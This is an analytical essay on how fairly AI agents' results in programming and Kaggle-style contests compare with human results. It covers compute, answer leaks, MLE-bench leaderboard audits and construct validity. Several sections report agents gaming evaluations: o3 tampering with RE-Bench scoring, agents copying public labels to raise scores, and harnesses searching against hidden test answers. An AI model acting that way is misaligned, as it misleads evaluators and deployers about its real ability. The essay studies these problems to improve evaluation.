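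| IOI 2026 | two 5-hour sessions | 50 per problem, at most one a minute | 535.4 | 498.27 |

In 2025 the agent ran for ten hours without human help. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), it led for most of the contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak (Psyho) overtook it and won. The other finalists all finished behind the agent. Psyho's win fits the pattern in RE-Bench, where extra hours helped people more than agents, though it is one result on one problem.

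In the 2026 heuristic problem, contestants had to arrange mirrors, beam splitters and light absorbers on a grid to produce a hundred different brightness levels with at most 200 changes of parts. The organisers had chosen a problem meant to suit people, and a human briefly led on the second day, but the agent won easily. 안 reports in *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?*, an article from the Korean broadcaster SBS, that the agent scored about seven times as much as the best human. That ratio depends on the contest's scoring function and doesn't mean the agent was seven times as good. Psyho gave a more useful measure, telling Understanding AI that people would probably need at least a few more days to match the result, though he stressed that this was a guess.

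AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) sets out the rules in the table. The rules barred submissions between 22:00 and 08:00, but the agent may have been able to keep improving its program during those ten hours while the finalists slept. If so, it had more time to work than they did.

In the algorithm division, the agent solved all five problems and the human runner-up solved three. The agent solved problem D after about three hours and problem E after almost six hours and five wrong attempts. A shorter contest might have left problem E unsolved, but the agent would still have won with 5,800 points, based on the points per problem listed in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026), where E is worth 2,500. According to The Decoder, Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said during the broadcast that the system had no internet access and consisted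 of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for using more computing power.

### NVIDIA and the 2026 olympiad

Ficek and colleagues ran their system during the IOI in August 2026, before the organisers released the problems to the public. The system had the same time and submission limits as the human contestants and used the same submission platform. Like them, it could run code locally but had no access to the internet. It scored 535.4 out of 600, which was 174 points above the gold threshold and 37 above the best human. Ficek and colleagues know of no earlier AI system that outscored the top contestant on an IOI problem set.

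The system was not an official entrant, however, and the olympiad did not supervise the run. The team reports its own compliance with the rules, and it could have withheld a bad result. Neither point is a reason to doubt the score, but OpenAI would have found a bad result harder to withhold at AtCoder, where spectators could watch the standings change.

The agent's lead over the best human was also not consistent across runs. After the contest, the team ran its standard method five more times on the same problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, with an average of 521.7, so at least one run scored below the top human's 498.27. Every run was far above the gold threshold, so the results support "gold-medal level" much better than "better than every contestant".

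Official grading can also affect the result in contests where experts have to judge the answers. A system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron models officially entered the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that the olympiad's graders gave it 30 points out of 42, one above the gold cutoff. The system's own checking software had estimated about 32, an error larger than the margin for gold. The researchers also let the system continue after the deadline, and it produced a better proof for the last problem. An independent panel gave that proof four points out of seven, which would have raised the total to 33.

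### Computing power

Computing power was not matched between the agent and the humans in any of these live entries. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) describes identical hardware for all participants at the 2025 AtCoder final, but it doesn't cover the computers that ran OpenAI's model. The 2026 contest pages set no limit on the computers used to run AI models. Ficek and colleagues report that their system used up to 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 graphics processors at once. They describe the result as a comparison of whole systems under equal time and submission limits, with unequal resources.

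The hardware let the system compete by generating up to 1,800 candidate programs for each problem and submitting 50 of them. To fit so many into five hours, the team compressed the model, which lowered its single-attempt score on the 2025 problems from 59.4% to 52.8% but made it 3.7 times as fast. They accepted a weaker model because having more candidates helped more than having better ones, a trade that a student at the olympiad can't make.

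Other contest rules, such as having to share a computer, have no clear equivalent for AI models. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), three students share one computer for five hours, so dividing the work is part of the challenge. OpenAI's entry in 2025 used several models and solved all twelve problems. Google's entry started ten minutes after the students and solved ten problems in a remote online environment, according to a company post quoted by Simon Willison (2025). Both entries also had five hours.

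Whether the difference in computing power makes a comparison unfair depends on the question. The NVIDIA result is valid for a company that needs a good program by this evening and can compare the cost of 760 processors with the cost of hiring an expert. Someone who wants to know whether the model reasons as well as an olympiad champion needs to know how much of the score came from producing thousands of candidates. That share was large on the 2025 problems, where the general version of the model scored 304 with one try at each problem and 502 with the full method.

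AtCoder treats computing power as a fairness issue among human contestants. In June 2025 it restricted highly automated uses of generative AI in its heuristic contests because they could create a "pay-to-win" structure in which money or computing power influences the results (AtCoder, 2025). In August 2026 it banned most generative AI from short heuristic contests (AtCoder, *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs*, 2026), though contestants may still use approved code-completion tools and AI translation of the problem statement. For long contests, AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) raises the possibility of separate divisions for people working alone and people working with AI.

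These rules affect what a human leaderboard measures. An agent that entered a heuristic contest before August 2026 may have faced people using chatbots, while one that enters a short contest now faces people who mostly work without them. The same finishing place could reflect different levels of performance in the two contests, even if the same people entered both.

### A person working with three agents

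On Kaggle, a person and several agents can share one place on the leaderboard. In March 2026, Chris Deotte of NVIDIA won a playground contest on predicting which customers would leave a telephone company. In NVIDIA's *Winning a Kaggle Competition with Generative AI–Assisted Coding* (2026), he describes how he guided three AI systems (GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which wrote over 600,000 lines of code and ran 850 experiments. The winning entry combined 150 predictive models from those experiments.

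Deotte had the AI systems explore the data, build simple models, look for better input variables and finally combine the best models. He chose this order and followed a playbook of methods used by Kaggle Grandmasters. The systems removed what he calls a bottleneck, the time it takes to write code for each new experiment.

The leaderboard shows only the joint result of Deotte and the agents, so this win is not evidence that an agent can finish first on its own. It is not a purely human result either, because one person could hardly have written that much code in a month. Separating their contributions would require entering the same contest with the agents alone and with Deotte alone.

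Entries made with the help of AI agents also complicate future comparisons. Kaggle's older leaderboards predate these agents, so they show what people could do with the tools of the time. A developer who places an agent on the March 2026 leaderboard would be comparing it with a field whose winner used three agents.

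## What does grading only the result let through?

MLE-bench's grading program receives only the predictions, with no record of how the agent produced them. Two agents that submit identical files get identical scores, even if one trained a model for 24 hours and the other copied the answers from a file it found.

In the cactus contest, 150 human teams have a perfect score, so a perfect score alone doesn't prove cheating. Cheating can also produce an ordinary score. Suppose a model gets 90% of the cases right, and its developer replaces its answers to a fifth of the cases with the true ones. The submission is then about 92% correct, the same score a slightly better model could get honestly.

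An agent can obtain answers without working them out. The contest files may contain them, the agent may remember them from training or find them online, or its harness may keep checking its attempts against the hidden answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) groups these routes similarly, and counts a readable answer file against an agent only if the agent read it. That condition matters because a leak in a contest doesn't prove that any particular medal depended on it.

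### Answers left in the contest files

MLE-bench's published list of known issues covers 11 of its 75 contests. In four of those, the files given to the agent reveal the answers.

| Contest | What the agent should predict | What gives the answer away |
|---|---|---|
| Random Acts of Pizza | whether a request for a free pizza succeeds | a field for the username of whoever gave the pizza |
| Kidney segmentation | the outlines of structures in images of tissue | files containing those outlines |
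| Smartphone positioning | where a phone was during a drive | the log of a more precise receiver on the same drive |
| Gesture recognition | the sequence of gestures in a video | labels left inside the test files |

The maintainers say the leaks make it trivial to get a perfect score in the pizza and smartphone contests and a near-perfect score in the kidney contest.

Three of the four leaks come from the way MLE-bench rebuilds its test sets. Kaggle's training data includes the answers, so a program that turns part of it into a new test set has to remove every copy of them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) identifies copies that the program missed. In the smartphone contest, for example, the program deleted the file of true positions but left the receiver log from which the organisers had derived them. In the kidney contest, it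 copied the outlines into the test folder. Kaggle's own test set never included them, so human entrants could not have used that leak.

Of the other seven known issues, three are crowded leaderboards and two are technical faults in contest files. A contest on molecules lacks the structures of the test molecules, which makes it harder for agents than it was for people. In a speech recognition contest, the same speakers can appear in the training and test data, which probably makes the task easier.

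The four leaking contests can add at most 4/75, or 5.3 percentage points, to an agent's medal rate, and only if the agent used all four leaks and would otherwise have won no medals in those contests. Known leaks therefore can't explain most of the rise from 17% to over 60%. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired the kidney, smartphone, gesture and molecule contests, then ran agents on a set of 30 contests that included these four but not the pizza contest. Their simple agent, Malena, won medals in 62.5% of the contests with the model GLM 5.2. This shows that an agent can reach such a rate without the known leaks, though it doesn't rule out leaks that nobody has found yet.

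The maintainers decided not to repair the contests straight away because new results would not have been comparable with existing ones. They announced a second version of the benchmark with all the fixes, and asked developers to keep counting the flawed contests until then. On October 1, 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues wrote that the original preparation programs still contained the bugs. Researchers also still use the pizza contest, which the maintainers say should be dropped. Its test set has 1,162 requests, and it is one of the ten contests in the harness study by Tam and colleagues.

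An agent that used the leak in the pizza competition should score close to 1 and win gold. None of the 14 medals that Ko and colleagues' agents won there was gold, so the agents probably earned them by modelling the data.

### Answers the agent remembers or looks up

*Glasseek* (2026), a study of web-searching agents, distinguishes internal leakage, where a model memorised answers during training, from external leakage, where an agent retrieves them from the web during the task. The two can occur together. A strong model may guess an answer from memory and then search only to confirm it, so its search history looks like research.

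*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) concludes that deep research agents' exceptional scores on public benchmarks are at least partly due to answers leaked on the web. It recommends giving every agent the same closed collection of documents to search.

MLE-bench forbids agents to look up published solutions, but some agents search the web for winning solutions to similar contests. Jin and colleagues point out that such a search can return the winning write-up for the contest the agent is working on. Blocking that contest by name is not enough, because Kaggle often runs new editions of a contest. For instance, a gold-medal notebook from the second AI Mathematical Olympiad prize reuses code from the winner of the first, so an agent working on the first contest could find part of the winning solution there.

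Jin and colleagues also measured how much an agent gains from other people's solutions to different contests. They collected advice from the top solutions to 148 Kaggle contests and gave it to an agent working on 12 others, after checking that none of the 148 could have borrowed from the 12. The advice raised the agent's normalised score by 123.9% on average and improved its results in all 12 contests. People routinely learn from past winners too, and an agent that does so is not cheating. But if advice from other contests can more than double a score, the winning solution to the same contest could raise it even more.

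A dispute over one MLE-bench entry shows how hard it is to tell these cases apart. *Add DALPHA MLE-Bench Results*, submitted by BenMyoung, would have put Cobra Agent, built by the company Dalpha, first on the leaderboard. Another user, pjwb-hue, noticed the agent's scores in AI4Code, a contest to put the cells of a programming notebook in the right order. They ranged from 0.855 to 0.861, just above the bronze threshold of 0.853, while the best of the 190 results from other agents was 0.836.

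The Dalpha team published some of the agent's code, and pjwb-hue found six design choices in it that matched the human winner's solution, which had been published in November 2022. The human runner-up had used a fundamentally different design. Pjwb-hue did not accuse the team of anything and said a language model could plausibly have reproduced the winning design from its training data.

BenMyoung said that the agent did not search the web and that it identified the important design choices through quick experiments on small samples. The team did not publish the agent's working logs, and the discussion ends without establishing whether the harness included solution templates or advice for particular contests. The agent might have worked out the design, remembered it, or received it from its harness.

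### Using the hidden score to search

An agent normally tries many solutions and must choose which one to submit. It can set aside part of the training data, known as validation data, and compare its solutions on that. If the harness instead grades each solution against the hidden answers, the agent no longer has to judge its own work.

Choosing this way inflates the score even if all the solutions are equally good. Suppose an agent has 100 models for the iceberg contest, each with a true log loss of 0.125, which is not good enough for gold. Suppose also that chance shifts each model's score on the 321 test images with a standard deviation of 0.017, and that these shifts have a correlation of 0.9 because the models tend to misjudge the same images. The luckiest model will then beat the true value by about

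2.51 × 0.017 × √(1 − 0.9) = 0.013

where 2.51 is the expected maximum of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution. Its log loss is about 0.112, better than the gold threshold of 0.11374. On new images it would do no better than the other 99.

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the effect on 14 MLE-bench contests by comparing the medal rate of the solutions their agents chose with that of the solutions that scored best on the hidden test.

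| Set-up | Chosen by the agents | Chosen by hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Three agents working separately | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents exchanging messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

Choosing solutions by their hidden test scores added 5 to 20 percentage points. The agents that exchanged messages found many good solutions but often failed to submit them, and choosing this way also concealed most of that serious weakness. These agents never saw a test score while they worked. An agent that uses the scores to decide what to try next could gain more.

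LoongFlow is an agent of this kind. hundredwz (2026) submitted its results in February, in *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*. Another user, AtrixTang, objected that LoongFlow's harness graded every attempt against the test answers and used the scores to guide an evolutionary search. AtrixTang said this measured "search efficiency over a leaked answer key" and asked for a separate leaderboard. A third user replied that many entries had published no code, so nobody could check whether they did the same.

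Hundredwz didn't respond to the objection in the discussion, although AtrixTang said the team had acknowledged the practice elsewhere. The maintainer joe-needham answered that the leaderboard shows whether source code is available but doesn't require it, and accepted the entry on February 20. The maintainers added a warning about leakage to the leaderboard soon after.

### The leaderboard with and without marked entries

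The leaderboard's maintainers tick a "Known Leakage" column when developers themselves state that their agent uses leaked test labels. An entry without a tick may therefore still use leaked labels that its developers haven't disclosed.

A version from February 2026 has ticks beside two agents, Disarray with a medal rate of 77.8% and LoongFlow with 62.7%. The best unmarked entries, MLEvolve and PiEvolve, both had 61.3%. Disarray led MLEvolve by 11 points in the easiest group of contests and 29 points in the hardest. Its developers have not published their code, so it isn't clear how much of this lead came from test scores and how much from combining four strong models. Test scores don't guarantee a large lead, since LoongFlow was only 1.4 points ahead of MLEvolve, although it used a smaller model.

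The maintainers later moved Disarray and LoongFlow to a separate table. In March 2026, a user responded by posting an audit of the leaderboard in the MLE-bench code repository (issue 138), based on the published code and technical reports. The table gives the auditor's findings for the leading agents and for Leeroo, a lower-ranked entry.

| Agent | Medal rate | Table | Did it use test scores, according to the auditor? |
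|---|---|---|---|
| Disarray | 77.8% | separate | yes, by its developers' own account |
| Famou-Agent 2.0 | 64.4% | main | yes, judging by its code |
| AIBuildAI | 63.1% | main | impossible to verify |
| CAIR MARS+ | 62.7% | main | no, according to its paper |
| LoongFlow | 62.7% | separate | yes, to guide its search |
| MLEvolve | 61.3% | main | no, judging by its code |
| PiEvolve | 61.3% | main | no, according to its paper |
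| Leeroo | 50.7% | main | yes, to decide when to stop |

The accusation against Famou-Agent 2.0 was the most serious because that agent led the main table. According to the auditor, its code scored every candidate solution on the hidden test, added a bonus for each medal colour, and used the total to guide an evolutionary search. The developers had told the maintainers that the agent received feedback only from validation data. The auditor also says that the developers emptied their public repository on March 15, after other users had raised concerns about test scores, but that earlier versions and copies still contain the old code.

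This is strong evidence about the published code, but not necessarily about the agent that earned the 64.4%. BenMyoung, whose own entry was under scrutiny at the time, said the repository contained the first version of Famou-Agent, not the one submitted. If that is right, the developers could have changed the scoring between the two versions, but the auditor found no published code that supported BenMyoung's statement.

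Leeroo's developers disclosed in their paper that the agent stops as soon as the grading program reports a medal. A medal report gives the agent less information than a full score would, but stopping there keeps it from replacing a medal-winning solution with a worse one, as GPT-4o sometimes did in its long runs.

The auditor found that 15 of the 28 entries in the main table had a complete published implementation, eight had part of their material published, and five had neither published code nor a published technical report. In the audit's full table, four entries used test scores (three versions of Famou-Agent, and Leeroo), 21 did not, and three were impossible to verify. For six of the 21 that did not, the only evidence was the developers' own paper.

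The auditor argued that the maintainers were punishing honesty, because they had moved agents whose developers disclosed the practice and presumed that teams who said nothing were innocent. The auditor proposed a single table with extra columns for hardware, outside knowledge and test scores, and saw no basis for treating test scores as a bigger advantage than hardware, which was up to seven times as fast for some entries as for others.

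The complaint about honesty is fair, but the comparison with hardware is weaker. An agent that relied on fast processors will work just as well on a company's own problem if the company buys them. But the company can't grade its attempts against answers that nobody has yet, so an agent that relied on test scores may do worse in real use than its medal rate suggests. That is a good reason to keep such results in a separate table, provided the maintainers can identify them.

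The maintainers paused new submissions on April 24, 2026. Jin and colleagues report that the pause was still in effect in the autumn and was partly due to concerns about fairness. *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)* (warlockee, 2026), an entry prepared during the pause, declares that the harness gives the agent no signals derived from the hidden test set. The agent, Orze, reportedly won medals in 20 of the 22 easiest contests in a single run.

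Such a declaration covers only one kind of problem. The official list of 22 contests includes one on taxi fares, in which Orze won no medal. warlockee blamed a fault in the grading program and replaced the contest with another in which Orze won gold. On the official list, Orze would have medals in 19 of 22 contests, or 86.4% instead of 90.9%.

The general picture of progress still holds after the audit. Leaving out Disarray lowers the top score from 77.8% to 64.4%, and leaving out every entry that the auditor accused or could not verify lowers it to 62.7%. Counting only entries whose code the auditor could inspect gives 61.3%, although the auditor says that even MLEvolve, which achieved that score, came with a collection of model recommendations specific to the benchmark. The results still support the claim that agents could win medals in about 60% of the contests by early 2026, but not that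 they had reached 78%.

### Shortcuts that agents find themselves

In the cases above, developers connected the test scores to the search, but agents can also find shortcuts on their own. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had gamed the scoring in about 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, but in fewer than 1% of its runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR attributed the difference to o3 usually being able to see the whole scoring program in RE-Bench. How often a model games the scoring can therefore depend heavily on what the task designers let it access.

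The problem has persisted since newer models replaced o3. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) summarises an experiment with 13 agents and 34 tasks. The agents had access to the labels used for a public score, while a second evaluation stayed private. The researchers found 403 runs in which an agent used a shortcut to raise its public score without improving on the private evaluation. Most of these agents copied the public labels into their predictions or trained on them. Because 403 is a count, it can't be compared with METR's 30% rate.

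Stronger models took such shortcuts more often, and pressure to improve the score made them do so sooner. If this also holds in contests with leaks, grading only the result will overrate the best agents most and exaggerate progress from one model to the next. Explicitly telling the models not to use the public labels mostly stopped the behaviour, so developers can reduce the problem with little effort.

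The experiment also shows that grading only the result can catch some shortcuts if there is a second set of hidden answers, because copied public labels don't help an agent on private cases. MLE-bench has no such second set, and its known leaks affect the test that decides the medals.

### Human entrants and leaks

People take advantage of leaks too. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) draws on more than a decade of Kaggle contests and warns that teams will exploit anything that helps them on the leaderboard, knowingly or not. In one contest, the organisers forgot to reset the dates on the files, and competitors could easily use them to make predictions. In another, on advertising fraud, the organisers accidentally sorted events with the same timestamp so that positive cases came after negative ones.

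Some leaks are harder to notice. Test data may contain near-duplicates of training data, or a published older version of the data may include the private answers. A team's model can learn from such a leak without the team realising it, and the final leaderboard records its score like any other.

The medal thresholds suggest that something similar happened in the pizza contest. A model at the bronze threshold put 31% of pairs of requests in the wrong order, compared with 24% at the silver threshold and only 2% at the gold threshold. At least ten teams therefore predicted the outcome almost perfectly, while the median team could barely predict it. Better modelling is unlikely to explain such a jump. The field that reveals the outcome is an obvious explanation, although the thresholds alone can't prove that those teams used it.

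In the contest on identifying dog breeds, the gold threshold is a log loss close to zero. To reach it, an entrant had to give nearly 100% probability to the correct breed for almost every photograph, even though some breeds look very similar. The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection with labels, so entrants could have found the answers outside the contest. Orze's results are consistent with top entrants having done this. It won gold in a contest on telling dogs from cats and medals in 19 others, but only beat the median in the dog breed contest. Because Orze had much newer image models than the original entrants, it would be expected to do better unless the top human scores came from something other than image recognition.

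When people use a leak, an honest agent looks worse. Suppose 30 of the 462 teams in the pizza contest had used the leak. An agent that beat all the remaining teams by careful modelling would finish 31st and win silver. Silver might be the best result possible without the leak, and Orze's silver in that contest may be a stronger result than it appears. An agent that used the leak would win gold and seem to be the better modeller.

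Repairing the agent's files therefore solves only part of the problem. It works for the kidney contest, where people never had access to the leak, so their scores are unaffected. If the field were removed from the pizza data, agents would have to predict the outcome without it, but the benchmark would still compare them with people who may have used it. Dropping the pizza contest, as the maintainers recommend, avoids both problems.

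## When is a solution unlike a human's a fair result?

A fair solution gives a contest's organiser what they want from it, such as good predictions or short routes. Some agents place high honestly with methods that few people would have tried, and an unfamiliar method is no reason to discount a result. An agent that copies answers from a leaked file, however high it places, hasn't done the task. One way to check a solution is to ask whether it would still be useful if the organiser learned exactly how it works and fixed any fault it relied on. A shorter delivery route would still be useful after the fix, but copied answers would be worthless.

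### The apple machines of AHC058

ALE-Agent first won a contest in December 2025, on a problem about machines that produce apples. There are ten types of machine, and each type has four levels. Level 0 machines produce apples, level 1 machines produce level 0 machines, and so on. On each of 500 turns, the entrant's program may pay to upgrade one machine, and the prices differ greatly. The aim is to finish with as many apples as possible.

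Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, took the setting from idle games, in which players reinvest what they earn to earn faster. He explains this in *AHC 058 解説* (itigo, 2025), a commentary published under his AtCoder name. If every machine runs at the same strength, the number of apples that a level x machine eventually yields grows roughly as t^(x+1), where t is the number of turns. At level 3 this is t^4, so doubling the number of turns yields about sixteen times as many apples. High-level upgrades therefore yield the most when made early, when the entrant can least afford them.

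Nochide wrote six solutions himself and worked out where each would have finished. They combine three standard methods. A greedy method makes whichever upgrade some rule currently ranks best. Simulated annealing starts from a complete plan and makes small random changes. It keeps the improvements and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes accepts a worse plan, but less often as time runs out. Beam search builds many plans side by side, one turn at a time, and after each turn keeps only the most promising, 5,000 in Nochide's version.

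| Nochide's solution | Score | Equivalent place |
|---|---|---|
| Simple greedy method | 454,913,997 | 680th |
| Annealing | 828,003,211 | 46th |
| Stronger greedy method | 831,401,060 | 31st |
| Stronger greedy method, then annealing | 843,057,477 | 12th |
| Beam search | 844,045,589 | 10th |
| Beam search, then annealing | 846,332,397 | 5th |

Annealing alone timed upgrades well but chose machine types poorly. Switching to a more expensive, more productive type means changing many turns at once, and a plan with only one of those changes is usually worse than the original. Nochide's stronger greedy method chooses the type first. It tries every type and level as a target, makes the upgrades that reach the target soonest, and then spends everything on that type. Annealing can then improve the timing.

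### What the agent did differently

According to Sakana AI, the winning program also went from a greedy method to annealing. Its greedy method used a "virtual power" rule, which values machines that are not yet running as if they were. The rule presumably helps because a machine that only supplies idle machines adds no apples yet. A greedy method that counted only apples would never pick it, even if it were the best choice in the long run.

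The annealing differed more. The usual small changes alter one of the 500 steps or swap two. ALE-Agent added three kinds of large change, which rebuild much of the plan with the greedy method. One such change can move the whole investment to another type of machine, so the program could keep revising a choice that Nochide's solutions mostly made before the annealing began. Sakana AI found that the large changes raised the final score significantly.

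Nochide had expected language models to do badly on this problem because he believed that a good greedy method required insight from experiments. He was stunned when the agent won, and he wondered how it had found such a clever form of annealing. But the insight he had in mind did not appear in the agent's logs, and he thought people were still better at the greedy part.

In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case in vision research. Earlier work had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback mechanisms, but their experiments indicate that these may not be necessary. Even experts are guessing about which skill a task requires until someone tries to solve it another way.

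ALE-Agent's method was also closer to a human's than Sakana AI's description of it as "a novel algorithm" suggests. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the heuristic contests at AtCoder, points out that yosupo, the human runner-up, also used large changes to escape from poor plans. He thinks the agent did better because it rebuilt those plans with a varied greedy method. In earlier contests, he says, the agent mostly used the methods that the problem setters expected and placed well by implementing them thoroughly. Nochide's best solution would have come fifth, so at least three people beat that solution too.

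The win was fair by the repair test. The program did not rely on any fault in the contest, and a factory that worked like the one in the problem would produce more apples by following the program's plans.

### Nearly a million points in Q*bert

An older case from Atari games had the opposite outcome. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained neural networks to play eight games. Their program made 798 random variations of a network, let each one play, and combined the 50 best into the next version.

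In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. One of the trained networks completed the first level and then began jumping from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers could not explain, the game did not move on to the second level, and the platforms started to blink while the score rose to nearly a million points. Although 22 of its 30 test games ended with a low score, this network averaged 263,242 points, while those from the other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137. Repairing the bug would remove nearly all of the first network's lead, so a reader who saw only the averages would greatly overestimate how well it plays compared with the others.

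Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a Q*bert strategy that is harder to classify. The agent gathered some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could keep repeating the manoeuvre.

This strategy doesn't exploit a bug. The game's designers made the enemy follow the player and decided how many points killing it earns. A person who wanted a high score could fairly do the same, so the agent's score is fair in that sense. But the score is poor evidence that the agent can get through the levels. An organiser who cares about that should count completed levels instead of points.

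### Testing hundreds of programs

ALE-Agent's approach to AHC058 differed from a person's mainly in scale, with hundreds or thousands of candidate programs instead of a dozen revisions. Repeated revision had also helped it in AHC047. According to Sakana AI, it moved from 82nd place to 21st in that contest by gradually adding more varied changes to its annealing. Nochide calls this volume of trial and error, combined with a language model's reasoning, an advantage humans do not have.

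An agent can match a person's result by writing many more programs, even if each one is much less likely to contain the winning idea. Suppose each of the agent's programs has a 1 in 500 chance of containing it. With twelve programs, the agent's chance of finding the idea is 1 − 0.998^12, or about 2%. With 1,000 programs, it is 1 − 0.998^1000, or about 86%. A person with a 15% chance per program needs only twelve programs to reach 86%. The final ranking would not distinguish the two, although each of the person's programs is 75 times as likely to contain the idea.

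One can argue that an agent that writes many programs uses the same skill as a human programmer, with different resources. Programmers also work by trial and error, and nobody accuses them of cheating when they use simulated annealing to search through millions of plans. The agent takes this practice one step further by trying many ways of making plans.

But trying many programs can take too long. If each test took a day instead of a few seconds, as it might when a company tries out a new warehouse layout, the agent in the example would get twelve trials in twelve days and a 2% chance of success. The approach also requires a way to identify a good program. Contests like AHC058 provide one, since an entrant can generate practice cases and score any program on them.

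Generating many programs helps least when the model almost never produces the right kind of idea. If each program has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 1,000 programs give only a 0.1% chance. In 2025, Sakana AI reported that ALE-Agent struggled with problems that did not suit annealing and with those that required designing an algorithm from experiments on how a program behaves. It sometimes kept improving parts of a program that hardly affected the score. So generating many programs amounts to the same skill, using different resources, when tests are reliable and take little compute and the model has some chance of a good idea. When any of these conditions is missing, an agent needs some other ability, and a contest that meets them all can't show whether the agent has that ability.

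### Buying a result

For some purposes, how an agent reached its result doesn't matter. A delivery company that pays for a shorter route can measure the route, and it saves the same amount of fuel whether the program that found it came from insight or from a thousand attempts. On this view, there is no reason to limit an agent to the methods a human would use.

Those who hold this view can add that critics tend to idealise people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of human competence. Human contestants also reuse old programs, follow hunches and get lucky, so an agent's win is not less meaningful because the agent didn't reason like an ideal contestant.

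This argument is sound for a buyer who needs only the result and can check it. It works less well for a developer who quotes a rank to persuade a company to use an agent on next month's problems. The company can't check results that don't exist yet, so it has to treat the rank as a prediction, and how reliable that prediction is depends on how the agent achieved the rank.

### Why a rank is informative about a person

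People readily generalise from one human skill to others, such as when they take a Kaggle medal as a sign of careful work. Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports the roboticist Rodney Brooks's view that this is justified for humans but not for machines. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of an algorithm trained to spot pedestrians, which can tell them apart from street signs but shouldn't be expected to know what the signs say. A human driver can't separate the skill of spotting pedestrians from everything else the driver knows.

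A medal is evidence of some other skill only if entrants with that skill win medals more often than entrants without it. Suppose 8% of the people who can plan a data project well win gold in a contest, compared with 1% of those who can't. A gold medal then makes the odds that its holder can plan well eight times higher. If agents win gold half the time whether or not they can plan well, an agent's gold medal doesn't change those odds, so it isn't evidence of planning skill. These figures are invented, and real figures for agents would have to come from studying agents, because the human ones don't carry over.

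Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies cognitive science's distinction between competence and performance to this problem. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability, and performance as observable behaviour. Machines often fail in ways that people do not, and Firestone asks when such failures reveal a deep difference in ability and when they are superficial. The Gemini programs that scored zero because they ran almost to the time limit look like a superficial failure, since a slightly earlier stopping time would have fixed them. The distinction also applies to success, as the Q*bert network performed superbly in a few games without being competent at Q*bert.

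*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. A system with unlimited prior knowledge or experience can become highly skilled at any number of tasks and still be unable to generalise. If two entrants get the same score, but one needed 20 practice problems and the other needed 20,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal.

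By that standard, ALE-Agent's win is weaker evidence of intelligence than the same win by a person, because its developers supplied advice on standard techniques and it tried many programs. These facts are a reason not to infer general intelligence from its rank, but they don't make the win unfair, because the contest was never presented as a measure of intelligence.

Tests of intelligence as Chollet defines it have a similar weakness. He built the ARC-AGI puzzles to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. A high score on ARC-AGI also needs support from other tasks before anyone can generalise from it.

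### Construct validity

Psychologists can't observe traits such as personality directly, so they have long had to justify generalising from test scores. They call a test construct-valid if it measures what it claims to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to AI benchmarks, defining construct validity as the degree to which a score is evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Even fewer (32.4%) included a comparison with people, and such a comparison does not establish validity.

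An exam written for people can mislead someone who uses it to test a model, because it may leave out skills that strong students have anyway. AIME, for example, is a mathematics contest that students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that success on AIME would therefore not predict how well a language model handles larger numbers, which such models struggle with. A student who does well on AIME can almost certainly multiply large numbers on paper, given time, so the exam didn't need to test that skill.

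*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two signs of construct validity that researchers can look for in scores across many tests. Scores on different tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of scores should distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). For Kaggle medals, this would mean that agents with more medals also do better on new data problems from companies, and that medals correlate more strongly with performance on those problems than with performance on, say, translation. Establishing this requires results from the same agents on other kinds of work, not just more Kaggle contests.

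### Research questions without a scoring function

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) provide some results of that kind. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was built for.

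An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 for model use and access to graphics processors. It could search the web, but neither paper was public yet. Researchers from the original teams then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

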